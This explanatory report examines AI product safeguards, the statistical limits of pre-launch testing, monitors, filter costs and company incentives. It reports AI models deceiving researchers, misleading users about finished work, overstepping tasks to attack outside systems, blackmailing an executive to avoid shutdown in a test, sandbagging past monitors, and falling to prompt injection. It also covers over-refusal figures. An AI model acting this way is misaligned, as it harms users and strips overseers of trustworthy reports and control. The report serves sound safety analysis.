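| Choice of apps | Users decide which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets | Partial: covered connectors, but device permissions exposed other apps | Partial: Apple restricted the Mac route; the Android route worked in November |
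| Approval of sensitive actions | Muse asks before actions such as emails and purchases | Partial or ineffective: Robb's address went out without his knowledge | No change known |
| Record of actions | A complete list of what Muse has done and plans to do | Live, but useful only to those who check it | Live |
| Keeping conversations out of AI training | Users can opt out | Partial: off by default | No change known |
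| Check on unprompted messages | None known | Unplanned | Meta says it has dealt with many of the reported cases |
| Confidential VM | Only the user holds the key | Deferred to "later this year" | No release known |

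## What testing before launch can and cannot show

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it announced that it would not, because of what its own tests had found. The next day it launched Dots, its always-on agents, on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, as Scribner (2026) reported in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*. OpenAI found the fault before launch, whereas in most of the earlier cases people outside the company found faults after launch.

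### The model OpenAI held back

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarizes a Platformer article, reports that Astra also regularly misled users about what it had and had not done. This fault is especially serious in an agent that works unattended, because the user may check only the agent's own report.

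News reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained it publicly. According to Reuters, she said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model keeps to what its developer and users want. She also said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised actions.

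People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. Persistence is part of what makes an agent worth paying for, because a model that keeps trying when it is blocked will finish more tasks, but sometimes it is blocked because it doesn't have permission.

OpenAI deserves credit for the decision, though it gave up less than it would have by withdrawing its only product. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and on the day it launched Dots it also released GPT-6.1 Sol, a less expensive model that it said came close to Astra on coding and computer use. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. That month, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

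### What Dots had at launch

OpenAI's new agents, called "dots", each have their own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A dot looks for ways to help without being asked. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), it does this background research with read-only tools, which cannot send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. Any action that follows has to pass separate checks. Purchases need the user's approval, and only the user can change passwords. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes secure sign-ins and Custom Rules that let users set their own preferences for what a dot may do.

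All of this comes from OpenAI's own description. The read-only limit is sensible because a dot that misjudges what its owner needs can waste time but cannot send anything. The limit would not stop a model from making things up, which is how Meta explained many of the strange messages its employees reported from Muse. A home address is neither a purchase nor a password, so protecting one in a Marketplace sale like Matt Robb's would depend on the separate checks and the rules he had set.

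TechSpot thought it might not be ideal for OpenAI to release Dots, a product with so much potential control, a day after holding back a model for its behaviour. OpenAI's executives, including Sam Altman, replied that Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned than the model it had dropped. Being better aligned than that model is a low bar, so the tests OpenAI ran before it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 are better evidence. They are among the most detailed that any developer has described.

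Early reviews add little evidence about safety. Platformer's Casey Newton was impressed when his dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and helped fill in an insurance document. These are fair tests of usefulness, but an agent that completes five tasks without a fault could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%.

### How much a clean result rules out

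To calculate that figure, suppose a product fails in a share p of conversations and a developer runs n independent tests. The chance that no test finds a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so the developer solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is about 3/n for small failure rates. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

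| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% limit) | Chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about nine times in ten. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce that fault about 1,000 times a day. Even careful testers can miss such a fault, because a popular product has more conversations in a few hours than its developer could test in a month.

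The 3/n formula holds only if the tests resemble real use. Red teams deliberately choose harder cases, so a clean result from them is stronger evidence against the faults they looked for than the same number of ordinary tests would be, but it is almost no evidence against faults nobody thought of.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The two groups may overlap.

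A random sample of 1,000 users would on average include one or two people from the larger group, and about 22% of such samples would include none. Ordinary conversations are therefore poorly suited to testing crisis safeguards, so developers have to collect or write difficult ones. OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and the model met the company's standards 91% of the time.

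Sampling error on that score is only about two percentage points either way, but deciding what counts as a good answer is harder. Clinicians who graded responses in these conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The test cases were also harder than most real ones, so the remaining 9% can't be applied directly to the 1.2 million people. But even if only 1% of them got one bad answer, that would be 12,000 people a week.

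### Long conversations

Running more short tests does not reveal failures that appear only in longer conversations. GPT-4o did worse on self-harm requests in conversations with several turns than on single prompts, but those conversations may also have been harder in other ways. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the extra turns by giving 15 models tasks such as writing code, either with the full instructions at once or with the same information spread over several messages. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower when the information was spread out.

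In long conversations, the models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled. This suggests that a long conversation mainly makes a model less predictable, so a tester who runs each case once could miss its failures. The experiment measured competence, not safety, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. Still, a model that loses track of a coding task would probably sometimes lose track of a warning sign too.

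Long tests also take a lot of computation for the evidence they provide. In a test of 1,000 conversations with 300 messages each, the model has to write about 150,000 answers, but these count as only 1,000 independent trials because the messages within a conversation influence one another. Even if all 1,000 conversations go well, the failure rate for such conversations could still be as high as 0.3%.

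### A tested model in an untested product

Developers often test a model without the safeguards it will have in the product. This helps them learn what happens if those safeguards fail, but the results describe a different system from the one customers will use.

OpenAI based one test of GPT-6 Astra on an incident earlier in 2026, when its agents compromised a third party's systems while running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident and paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks as bait, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

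Both models were tested without their usual cyber safeguards, and OpenAI warned that the figures do not describe normal use. It believes the safeguards then in its products would have prevented the incident. So the 56% probably overstates what a customer of the older model would have seen. OpenAI did not give the number of runs in that post, so readers cannot calculate how high Astra's true rate could be despite its result of zero.

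With consumer agents, the more worrying difference is that the product adds abilities that the tests of the model did not include. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By the rule of three, a sample of that size could expose quite rare faults. But the tasks came from the company's own coding work, and a dot also replies to bookkeepers and books travel.

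Four thousand connected apps form about eight million pairs, and a fault may appear only when an agent combines two of them, for example by copying something from a private calendar into a message to a customer. Most pairs are harmless, so testers don't need to try them all, but they have to guess which ones matter.

### When a model recognises the test

A test is a poor guide to behaviour if the model can tell that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can tell in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 0.83, meaning that given one transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time.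 Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic found a large difference in behaviour. In their invented scenario, Claude Opus 4 managed a company's email, learned that an executive was about to shut it down, and found evidence that he was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was in a test.

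The comparison does not prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because the researchers did not assign the two beliefs at random. The model may have been more suspicious in runs where it was already inclined to be careful. Nobody has shown, either, that blackmail in a contrived office scenario predicts how a chatbot treats a teenager. But the same doubt applies to tests that simulate users in distress. A model that recognises the simulation may take more or less care than it would with a real person, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

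One remedy is to build tests from real work, as OpenAI did with the Codex tasks. Another is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which may include signs that it has identified the situation as a possible test. The second method became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the model had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform deliberately, it could do so without being detected by the monitors.

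If the system that raised the flags relied partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop in flags on the Codex tasks could be because the model reveals less. OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion. It says that the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it, and that its alignment tests overall show a model less likely to break safety rules. The large gap in the bait test supports OpenAI's view, because that test measured what the models did.

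### Updates between tests

Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, GPT-6 Sol and Luna later the same month, and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have been the next release, failed the alignment tests within the month. This is a clear warning against assuming that an update is at least as safe as the version before it.

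Developers guard against the return of old faults with regression tests, which repeat attacks that worked on earlier versions. Detecting a general decline takes a large number of tests. Suppose an update doubles a chatbot's failure rate from 1% to 2%, and the developer tests each version 1,000 times. On average, the developer will see 10 failures before the update and 20 after it, a difference that falls just short of the usual 95% standard for ruling out chance.

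The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that changing a model's personality can be enough to cause harm. Companies that build on someone else's model face the same problem with less warning, as the new version of Gemini showed during the McGill audit.

### Simulated users, small releases and monitors

Developers have ways to address most of these problems. They can simulate long conversations by having one model play a user over many messages, which OpenAI has done for mental health since February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests that include attacks over several turns and mental health conversations in which simulated users push the model towards bad answers. Simulation is cheap and puts no real person at risk. Its weakness is that the simulated user behaves as the developer imagines a troubled person would, which may not match how real people behave.

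A staged release tests a product with real users rather than with conversations that testers imagine. If a company let 5,000 customers use a product for two weeks, and each had ten conversations a day, there would be 700,000 conversations, and a fault that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about 70 times. Ordinary tests before launch cover far fewer conversations.

The 70 cases are useful only if someone notices them and the early users resemble the later ones. Dots went first to subscribers on two of OpenAI's more expensive plans, while business, education and healthcare customers could try a beta version if an administrator turned it on. Altman told reporters to expect a mass-market version for billions of people "someday". If the assistant worked well for professionals who pay for it, that would be a reasonable basis for offering it to more professionals, but a weak one for offering it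 to 14-year-olds.

The time between release stages also limits what testing can show. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's most advanced hacking abilities restricted for longer. A few days may be enough to spot a crash or an obvious insult, but finding out whether people become dependent on a chatbot takes months.

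Critics also object to the principle of gradual release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Fortune (2025) that it may expose the real world to harmful behaviour "before being fully mitigated". The first users do carry a risk, but the alternative is usually a full release with the same undiscovered faults. The objection is strongest when the company already knows about the fault, or when the people at risk never joined the trial, as with the women in Grok's pictures.

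Testing continues after launch through monitoring. OpenAI uses classifiers to monitor all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company. They check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. OpenAI expects some false alarms, and these can outnumber real ones when harm is rare. Suppose one task in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful tasks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million tasks, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and interrupt about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

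Passing a monitor's alarms to the user has the same weakness as asking for frequent approval. A monitor that flags only the clearest cases raises fewer false alarms but misses more of the less clear ones. OpenAI says that monitoring cannot replace a well-behaved model.

Another weakness is that the company judging the test results also wants to sell the product. Independent testers help with this. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research both tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment. The institute also tested the model's monitorability, meaning how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. The usefulness of such tests depends largely on the testers' access. Someone who can only type into the finished app, as most reporters must, may find a fault but cannot tell whether the model, a filter or a setting caused it. Testers learn more if they can read the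 model's reasoning, turn off individual safeguards and start several weeks before release. They also need to be free to publish bad results. Unless the law requires an audit, the developer decides how much of this to allow.

### Faults that tests missed and findings that companies overruled

When a product causes harm, people often say the company should have tested it more, and sometimes they are right. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025. Character.AI's crisis pop-up might have served people better in its first weeks if somebody had tested it with an explicit cry for help. Better tests would probably have found both faults.

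In other cases, someone had already found the problem. Meta's child safety staff had objected to romantic characters. Anthropic published how often attacks on its browser agent succeeded and limited its pilot accordingly. OpenAI released the April update despite its experienced testers' unease. These decisions depended on whether the people who knew of the problem could stop or shrink the launch, and on what standard the company had set before it saw the results, so more testing would not have changed them.

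From outside, a fault that testing missed can look identical to one the company knew about before launch. The best way to tell them apart is by the date of the company's first record of the fault. If the record was made after launch, the tests missed the fault or nobody ran the right one. If it was made earlier, someone decided to go ahead, and that person's reasons matter more than the design of the test. Companies sometimes blur this difference by promising new evaluations after an incident, even though they already had enough warning from earlier evaluations or their own staff.

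OpenAI released the first of its two troubled updates, then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. In 2026 it blocked the second. The promise may have led to that decision, but the type of fault may also have mattered. Users liked the flattering model, at least at first, but hardly anyone would pay for an agent that lies about what it has done.

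## How developers choose safeguards and why the same ones go missing

The table shows the state of 25 safeguards from the cases, at launch or on the date shown. Strong evidence is a company's own admission or published description, or outside tests that the company did not dispute. Moderate evidence is internal messages, accounts from several insiders, a single outside test, or a reasonable inference. Weak evidence is an untested allegation, one person's account, or no sign that anyone had planned the safeguard.

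| Product | Safeguard | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More time for red teaming, May 2024 | Declined | Weak: the Raine family's allegation |
| ChatGPT | Test of long conversations, May 2024 | Unplanned | Moderate: inference from later scores |
| ChatGPT | Age prediction, parental controls and trusted contacts, May 2024 | Unplanned | Weak: no plan known |
| ChatGPT | Sycophancy test, April 2025 | Deferred | Moderate: insiders' accounts |
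| ChatGPT | Holding back the April 2025 update | Declined | Strong: OpenAI's admission |
| ChatGPT | Self-harm training and filter, to August 2025 | Ineffective | Strong: OpenAI's admission |
| ChatGPT | Human review of dangerous conversations, August 2025 | Partial | Strong: OpenAI's description |
| Character.AI | Teenagers' model and parental controls, 2022 | Unplanned | Moderate: inference from the company's dates |
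| Character.AI | Crisis pop-up, October 2024 | Ineffective | Moderate: reporters' tests |
| Meta AI | Parental controls, March 2024 | Declined | Moderate: employees' messages |
| Meta AI | Bar on romantic chat with teenagers, March 2024 | Declined | Moderate: employees' messages |
| Meta AI | Bar on sexualised underage characters, April 2025 | Ineffective | Strong: Meta's admission |
| Grok | Block on revealing edits, December 2025 | Declined | Moderate: insiders' accounts of ignored warnings |
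| Grok | Image limits, January 2026 | Partial | Strong: several outside tests |
| Grok | Age check, January 2026 | Ineffective | Moderate: one outside review |
| Kumma bear | Limits on sexual content, 2025 | Ineffective | Strong: outside tests, then withdrawal |
| Business agent platforms | Optional guardrails, 2025 | Partial | Strong: developers' documents |
| Comet | Defence against prompt injection, July 2025 | Ineffective | Strong: outside tests |
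| Comet | Approval step, July 2025 | Unplanned | Weak: no plan known |
| Claude for Chrome | Advanced filters, August 2025 | Partial | Strong: Anthropic's description |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Logged-out mode, October 2025 | Partial | Strong: OpenAI's description |
| Muse | Confidential VM, September 2026 | Deferred | Strong: Meta's announcement |
| Muse | Control over which apps it can read | Partial | Moderate: tests two months after launch |
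| Muse | Approval before sharing an address | Partial | Weak: one user's account |
| Muse | Check on unprompted messages | Unplanned | Weak: no plan known |

In 13 of the 25 entries, the company had shipped a safeguard that had gaps or failed in use, and in the other 12 the safeguard was missing. These counts are rough because some entries combine several safeguards and most of these products drew attention after something went wrong.

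The strength of the evidence depends on the state. Anyone with an account can find a filter that fails, so most of the ineffective and partial entries rest on strong evidence. Showing that a company turned a safeguard down, or that nobody there ever thought of one, is much harder. New information can also change an entry's state. OpenAI's missing sycophancy test looks unplanned from the company's own description, but *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, 2025) reported that work on such tests was already under way, which makes the test deferred.

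Deferral is probably more common than two entries suggest, because outsiders can see it only when a company has announced a plan. In September 2025, OpenAI previewed its safety work for the next 120 days, including trusted contacts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The feature launched in May 2026, more than four months after that period ended. OpenAI had promised only "a focused effort" to launch as much as possible within the year.

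All five safeguards that developers declined were for chatbots, and five of the seven partial ones were for agents. An agent can't work without permissions and logins, so its developers have to think about limits from the start. These developers also had the chatbot cases to learn from. But part of the difference may come from the evidence, since lawsuits and leaks have exposed far more internal argument about chatbots than about agents.

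### The choice as a company faces it

Suppose a company is deciding whether to add a safeguard. Let H be the harm it would prevent in a year, expressed in money, and s the share of that harm that the company itself bears through lost customers, legal claims and staff time. Against this stand the costs of building the safeguard (B), launching later (D), extra computing (C) and false refusals, including any other harmless use it discourages (F). A company that looks only at its own accounts will add the safeguard if

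s × H > B + D + C + F

If a safeguard would prevent $10 million of harm and cost $2 million, it is worth having. But a company that bears 10% of the harm would save only $1 million by adding it, so it would lose money. It would have to bear more than 20% of the harm to make money from the safeguard.

The share of the loss that falls on the developer varies greatly with the kind of harm. A customer whose agent lies about what work it has finished will notice and may cancel, so the developer bears much of the loss. The women whose photographs Grok altered were often not xAI's customers, so they had no subscription to cancel. Lawsuits increase the developer's share, while terms that make users responsible for their agents, like Meta's and Anthropic's, reduce it.

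Managers rarely do this calculation explicitly, and many care about harm that will never cost their company money. The inequality is still useful for checking excuses. An off switch for Meta's AI characters would have cost almost nothing to build or run, so if it was rejected because of cost, that cost must have come mainly from people using the characters less. The calculation also depends on someone estimating H, so a harm missing from the risk list counts as zero, however cheap the safeguard.

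### What false alarms do to the sum

A chatbot might have 1,000 harmful conversations a day and 10 million harmless ones. If a filter catches 800 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the harmless ones (50,000), just 800 of its 50,800 flags, or about 1.6%, are correct.

Whether the filter is worth using depends on what happens after a flag. The amounts below are invented and assume that each harmful conversation does $200 of harm on average, of which the company bears 10%. Wrongly ending a conversation costs the company $1 in lost business, while wrongly showing a helpline number costs two cents. Reviewers earn $30 an hour and need five minutes per flag, so reviewing every flag would take about 530 people working eight-hour shifts. We also assume that ending or reviewing a harmful conversation prevents all of its harm, and that showing the helpline number prevents a quarter.

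| Response to a flag | Daily cost to the company | Harm prevented | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the conversation | $50,000 | $160,000 | $16,000 |
| Send it to a reviewer | $127,000 | $160,000 | $16,000 |
| Offer a helpline | $1,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 |

All three responses prevent more harm than they cost, but only the helpline saves the company money. The company would have to bear about 41% of the harm before ending conversations became its better choice. This difference may be one reason crisis messages are so common and human review is so rare. Ending the conversation could also do harm in a real crisis, which strengthens the case for the helpline. A company can also combine responses, for example by showing the helpline number after every flag and sending only the most alarming conversations to reviewers.

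A mild response, such as showing a helpline number, works only when the person at risk is the user. Someone who is editing a stranger's photograph to make them appear undressed will ignore the number, so a filter on image edits has to refuse the request. Every false alarm then means refusing a legitimate edit.

Messages about suicide are more common than the harm in this example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, about 7% of the messages flagged by the same filter would be real cases. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

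Anthropic's automatic check in Claude Code shows how a developer can make false alarms less disruptive. A fast first stage, tuned to flag actions readily, wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions in a test. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, and this cut the false alarm rate to 0.4%. However, it also raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic can tolerate the remaining false alarms because each one normally leads to a single retry, in which the agent looks for a safer way to do the task.

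### What filters cost in practice

Some of the best public figures on the drawbacks of safeguards come from Anthropic's filters that block requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) says such drawbacks "limited the deployment viability" of that system. The new version adds about 1% to computing costs and wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use. For 10 million harmless queries, that would mean 5,000 false refusals, compared with 38,000 additional refusals under the first version.

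Most of the saving came from screening in two stages. The first check needs very little computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made. It screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more powerful filter. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the company often begins a launch with stricter policies and relaxes them as it learns more. In some launches, it has used as much as 16% of its total computing for this kind of safety reasoning.

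Given these figures, it is hard to argue that good filters are generally too expensive. Both companies accepted large costs where they considered the danger serious, and Anthropic then found a much cheaper method. An equally good filter for emotional dependence might still cost more, because an unhealthy friendship with a chatbot is harder to define than a request for a nerve agent recipe.

False refusals vary even more than computing costs. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological sequences, found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but less than 7% of the harmless sequences. The task is specialised, so these results reveal little about everyday chat, but they show that a developer can sometimes avoid most false refusals without giving up much caution.

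People get rid of safeguards that interrupt them too often. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed its permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A false alarm may therefore lead the user to switch off protection against real danger.

### Launch dates and measures of engagement

Competition gives developers more to lose from a delay. The clearest example would be GPT-4o, if the Raine family is right that its launch was rushed. Muse also offers some support, if the anonymous source is right that Meta's managers wanted its security repairs done without a delay.

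A launch deadline can explain why safeguards are missing in the first weeks, but not why they are still missing much later. Character.AI operated for two years before it added a crisis message. Competition also did not stop OpenAI from dropping GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, though its rivals were as strong as ever.

Measures of engagement, such as how often people return, have a more lasting effect. A company can see within days if a safeguard reduces engagement, while the harm the safeguard prevents may never appear in the company's data. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for ChatGPT. Trial users were more likely to return each day to the flattering version that OpenAI released that month, known internally as HH. Three employees told the reporters that before the release, the team responsible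 for the chatbot's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

This account conflicts with OpenAI's statement in its review that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Perhaps the discussion in the channel never became a formal test result. If the employees are right, OpenAI's managers had a more specific warning than the company has admitted.

The pressure continued after OpenAI withdrew HH. The company went back to a version from March that Altman had also described as too sycophantic, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5 was less flattering, but some users found it cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

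At xAI, Elon Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The reporters also obtained instructions for Grok's companion characters. One told a character to be jealous and expect the user's "undivided adoration", and another called for a connection that leaves users wanting more. During the January 2026 scandal over Grok undressing people in photographs, its average daily downloads were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Publicity and a new model may account for some of that increase, but the rise in downloads gave the company little commercial reason to hurry.

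OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended the attention to returning users by saying that people come back to a useful product. That is true of most users, but a count of returns doesn't distinguish someone who finds ChatGPT helpful from someone who depends on it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not prove that heavy use caused the problems, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. But it is a reason to examine the most active customers more closely, even though they look best in the company's figures.

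Engagement does not explain the failures of browser agents. A hidden comment can make Comet read a user's email, for example, but this flaw does not increase engagement. Character.AI also gave up some engagement when it ended open-ended chat with teenagers, though only under heavy legal pressure.

### Safety frameworks and product ownership

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out the risks they test for and their conditions for releasing a model. Staufer and colleagues found references to such frameworks for 15 of the 30 agents they studied. The system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concentrated on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. This focus makes sense because a company cannot undo a catastrophe, and a launch gate for every possible annoyance would stop all releases. But everyday harms may get weaker checks because no gate covers them.

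This seems to have happened at OpenAI. In its review of the April 2025 update, OpenAI wrote that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than the one for the risks it tracked. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for users in distress. In April 2025, the company removed mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before a launch, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. That category concerned attempts to sway large numbers of people, so keeping it might not have led to a test for flattery. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models in October 2025, 17 months after it released GPT-4o.

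Meta's documents have a similar emphasis. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a broader and stricter framework. In its report on Muse Spark the same month, Meta justified the release by stating that its safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to "acceptable levels", though it had also done broader safety testing. A model can pass every test for catastrophic risk and still give a stranger somebody's address. At xAI, the tiny AI safety team was responsible for major dangers such as cyberweapons, and a few senior leaders were responsible for the company's other safety work.

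Meta's companion chatbots are a counterexample, because the company had detailed rules on everyday conversations and those rules allowed the harm. A wider framework helps only if its rules are good. Kumma's failures suggest that companies without any framework are not obviously better at everyday safety either.

A finished product may also have no one person responsible for its safety. The World Economic Forum article argues that people who work on responsible AI are often cut off from those who handle abuse on online services. Grok fits this description. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that X's safety staff repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images, but had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's usual method for finding child abuse material compared pictures with a database of known images, so it would not automatically detect a newly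 generated one. Three senior people responsible for safety announced their departures in early December, just before the surge.

The warnings are the best evidence that xAI declined a safeguard, but they come from anonymous insiders, and the report does not show that anyone proposed the exact block that X introduced in January. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found poor age verification and failing moderation in tests across Grok's app, website and X account, so the gaps went well beyond one feature.

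Control of a business agent is split between the platform's developer and the companies that build on the platform. The developer cannot foresee everything its customers will build, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on HubSpot's platform as a joint product that neither side fully controls.

But a clear owner can also make a bad decision. In the messages that Reuters reported, Meta employees said that Mark Zuckerberg, who has the most authority in the company, had rejected parental controls. Even at xAI, confusion lower down in the company does not explain everything, because Musk took a close interest in Grok and could have ordered a block at any time.

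### Tolerance of known faults

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. It describes how an organisation can drift far from its own standards without anyone deciding to abandon them. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's rocket boosters on earlier flights. Those flights all returned safely, and each return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed and seven people died.

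Willison (2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies this idea to AI companies and prompt injection. Willison wonders whether anyone will care about the problem without a famous case of serious financial loss. Perplexity's behaviour fits this concern fairly well. It opened Comet to everyone when researchers had demonstrated many attacks but nobody had reported a large theft.

Grok's image tools are a more disturbing example, because people were already being harmed. One worker on those tools told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress someone were common from the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June, a post complaining about such pictures got more than 27 million views. The company faced few consequences for months, and in December it made image editing easier. A fault like this can seem harmless to the company because other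 people bear the harm.

xAI appears to have lowered its standards deliberately rather than let them drift. The company asked staff to sign a waiver about sexual content and changed its earlier practice of keeping such material out of their reviews.

Anthropic's browser agent fits this pattern least well. Anthropic also released it with a known fault, but published the failure rate, limited the first release to 1,000 people and tested later versions against stronger attacks. Accepting a risk differs from normalising it if the company sets a standard beforehand and tightens the product when evidence comes in. A long period without reported harm is poor evidence of safety, especially when few people have had a reason to attack the product.

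### The developers' side

Some harms appear only when many people use a product. OpenAI wrote after the April update that its "evals won't catch everything" and that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone. In March 2025, Altman began to receive strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT uniquely understood them. Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, regarded this as behaviour the company "hadn't seen before".

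Other people at OpenAI had seen a similar problem. In 2020 the company supplied the model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In response to the debate that followed, OpenAI parted ways with Replika and in 2021 prohibited developers from using its models for adult content. But four years later it had no launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

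Developers are also right that overcautious products fail people. In the Replika debate, some OpenAI employees argued that adults should be free to use such an app, and some Replika users said they relied on their chatbot to manage depression. A homework helper that refuses every question about war would be of little use for history homework. But a safer model can also be more useful. When Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, they found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said it gave advice suited to the person's symptoms instead of just recommending a crisis line. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

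Finally, hindsight makes omissions look obvious. Once a product has caused harm, people tend to remember the warning that predicted it and forget the many others about dangers that never appeared. A fairer judgment depends on what the company knew at the time, how specific the warning was and how much a remedy would have cost. Meta's record on parental controls looks bad even by this standard, because staff asked for a particular, inexpensive feature before the harm became public. The testers' unease about GPT-4o was vaguer, at least by OpenAI's account.

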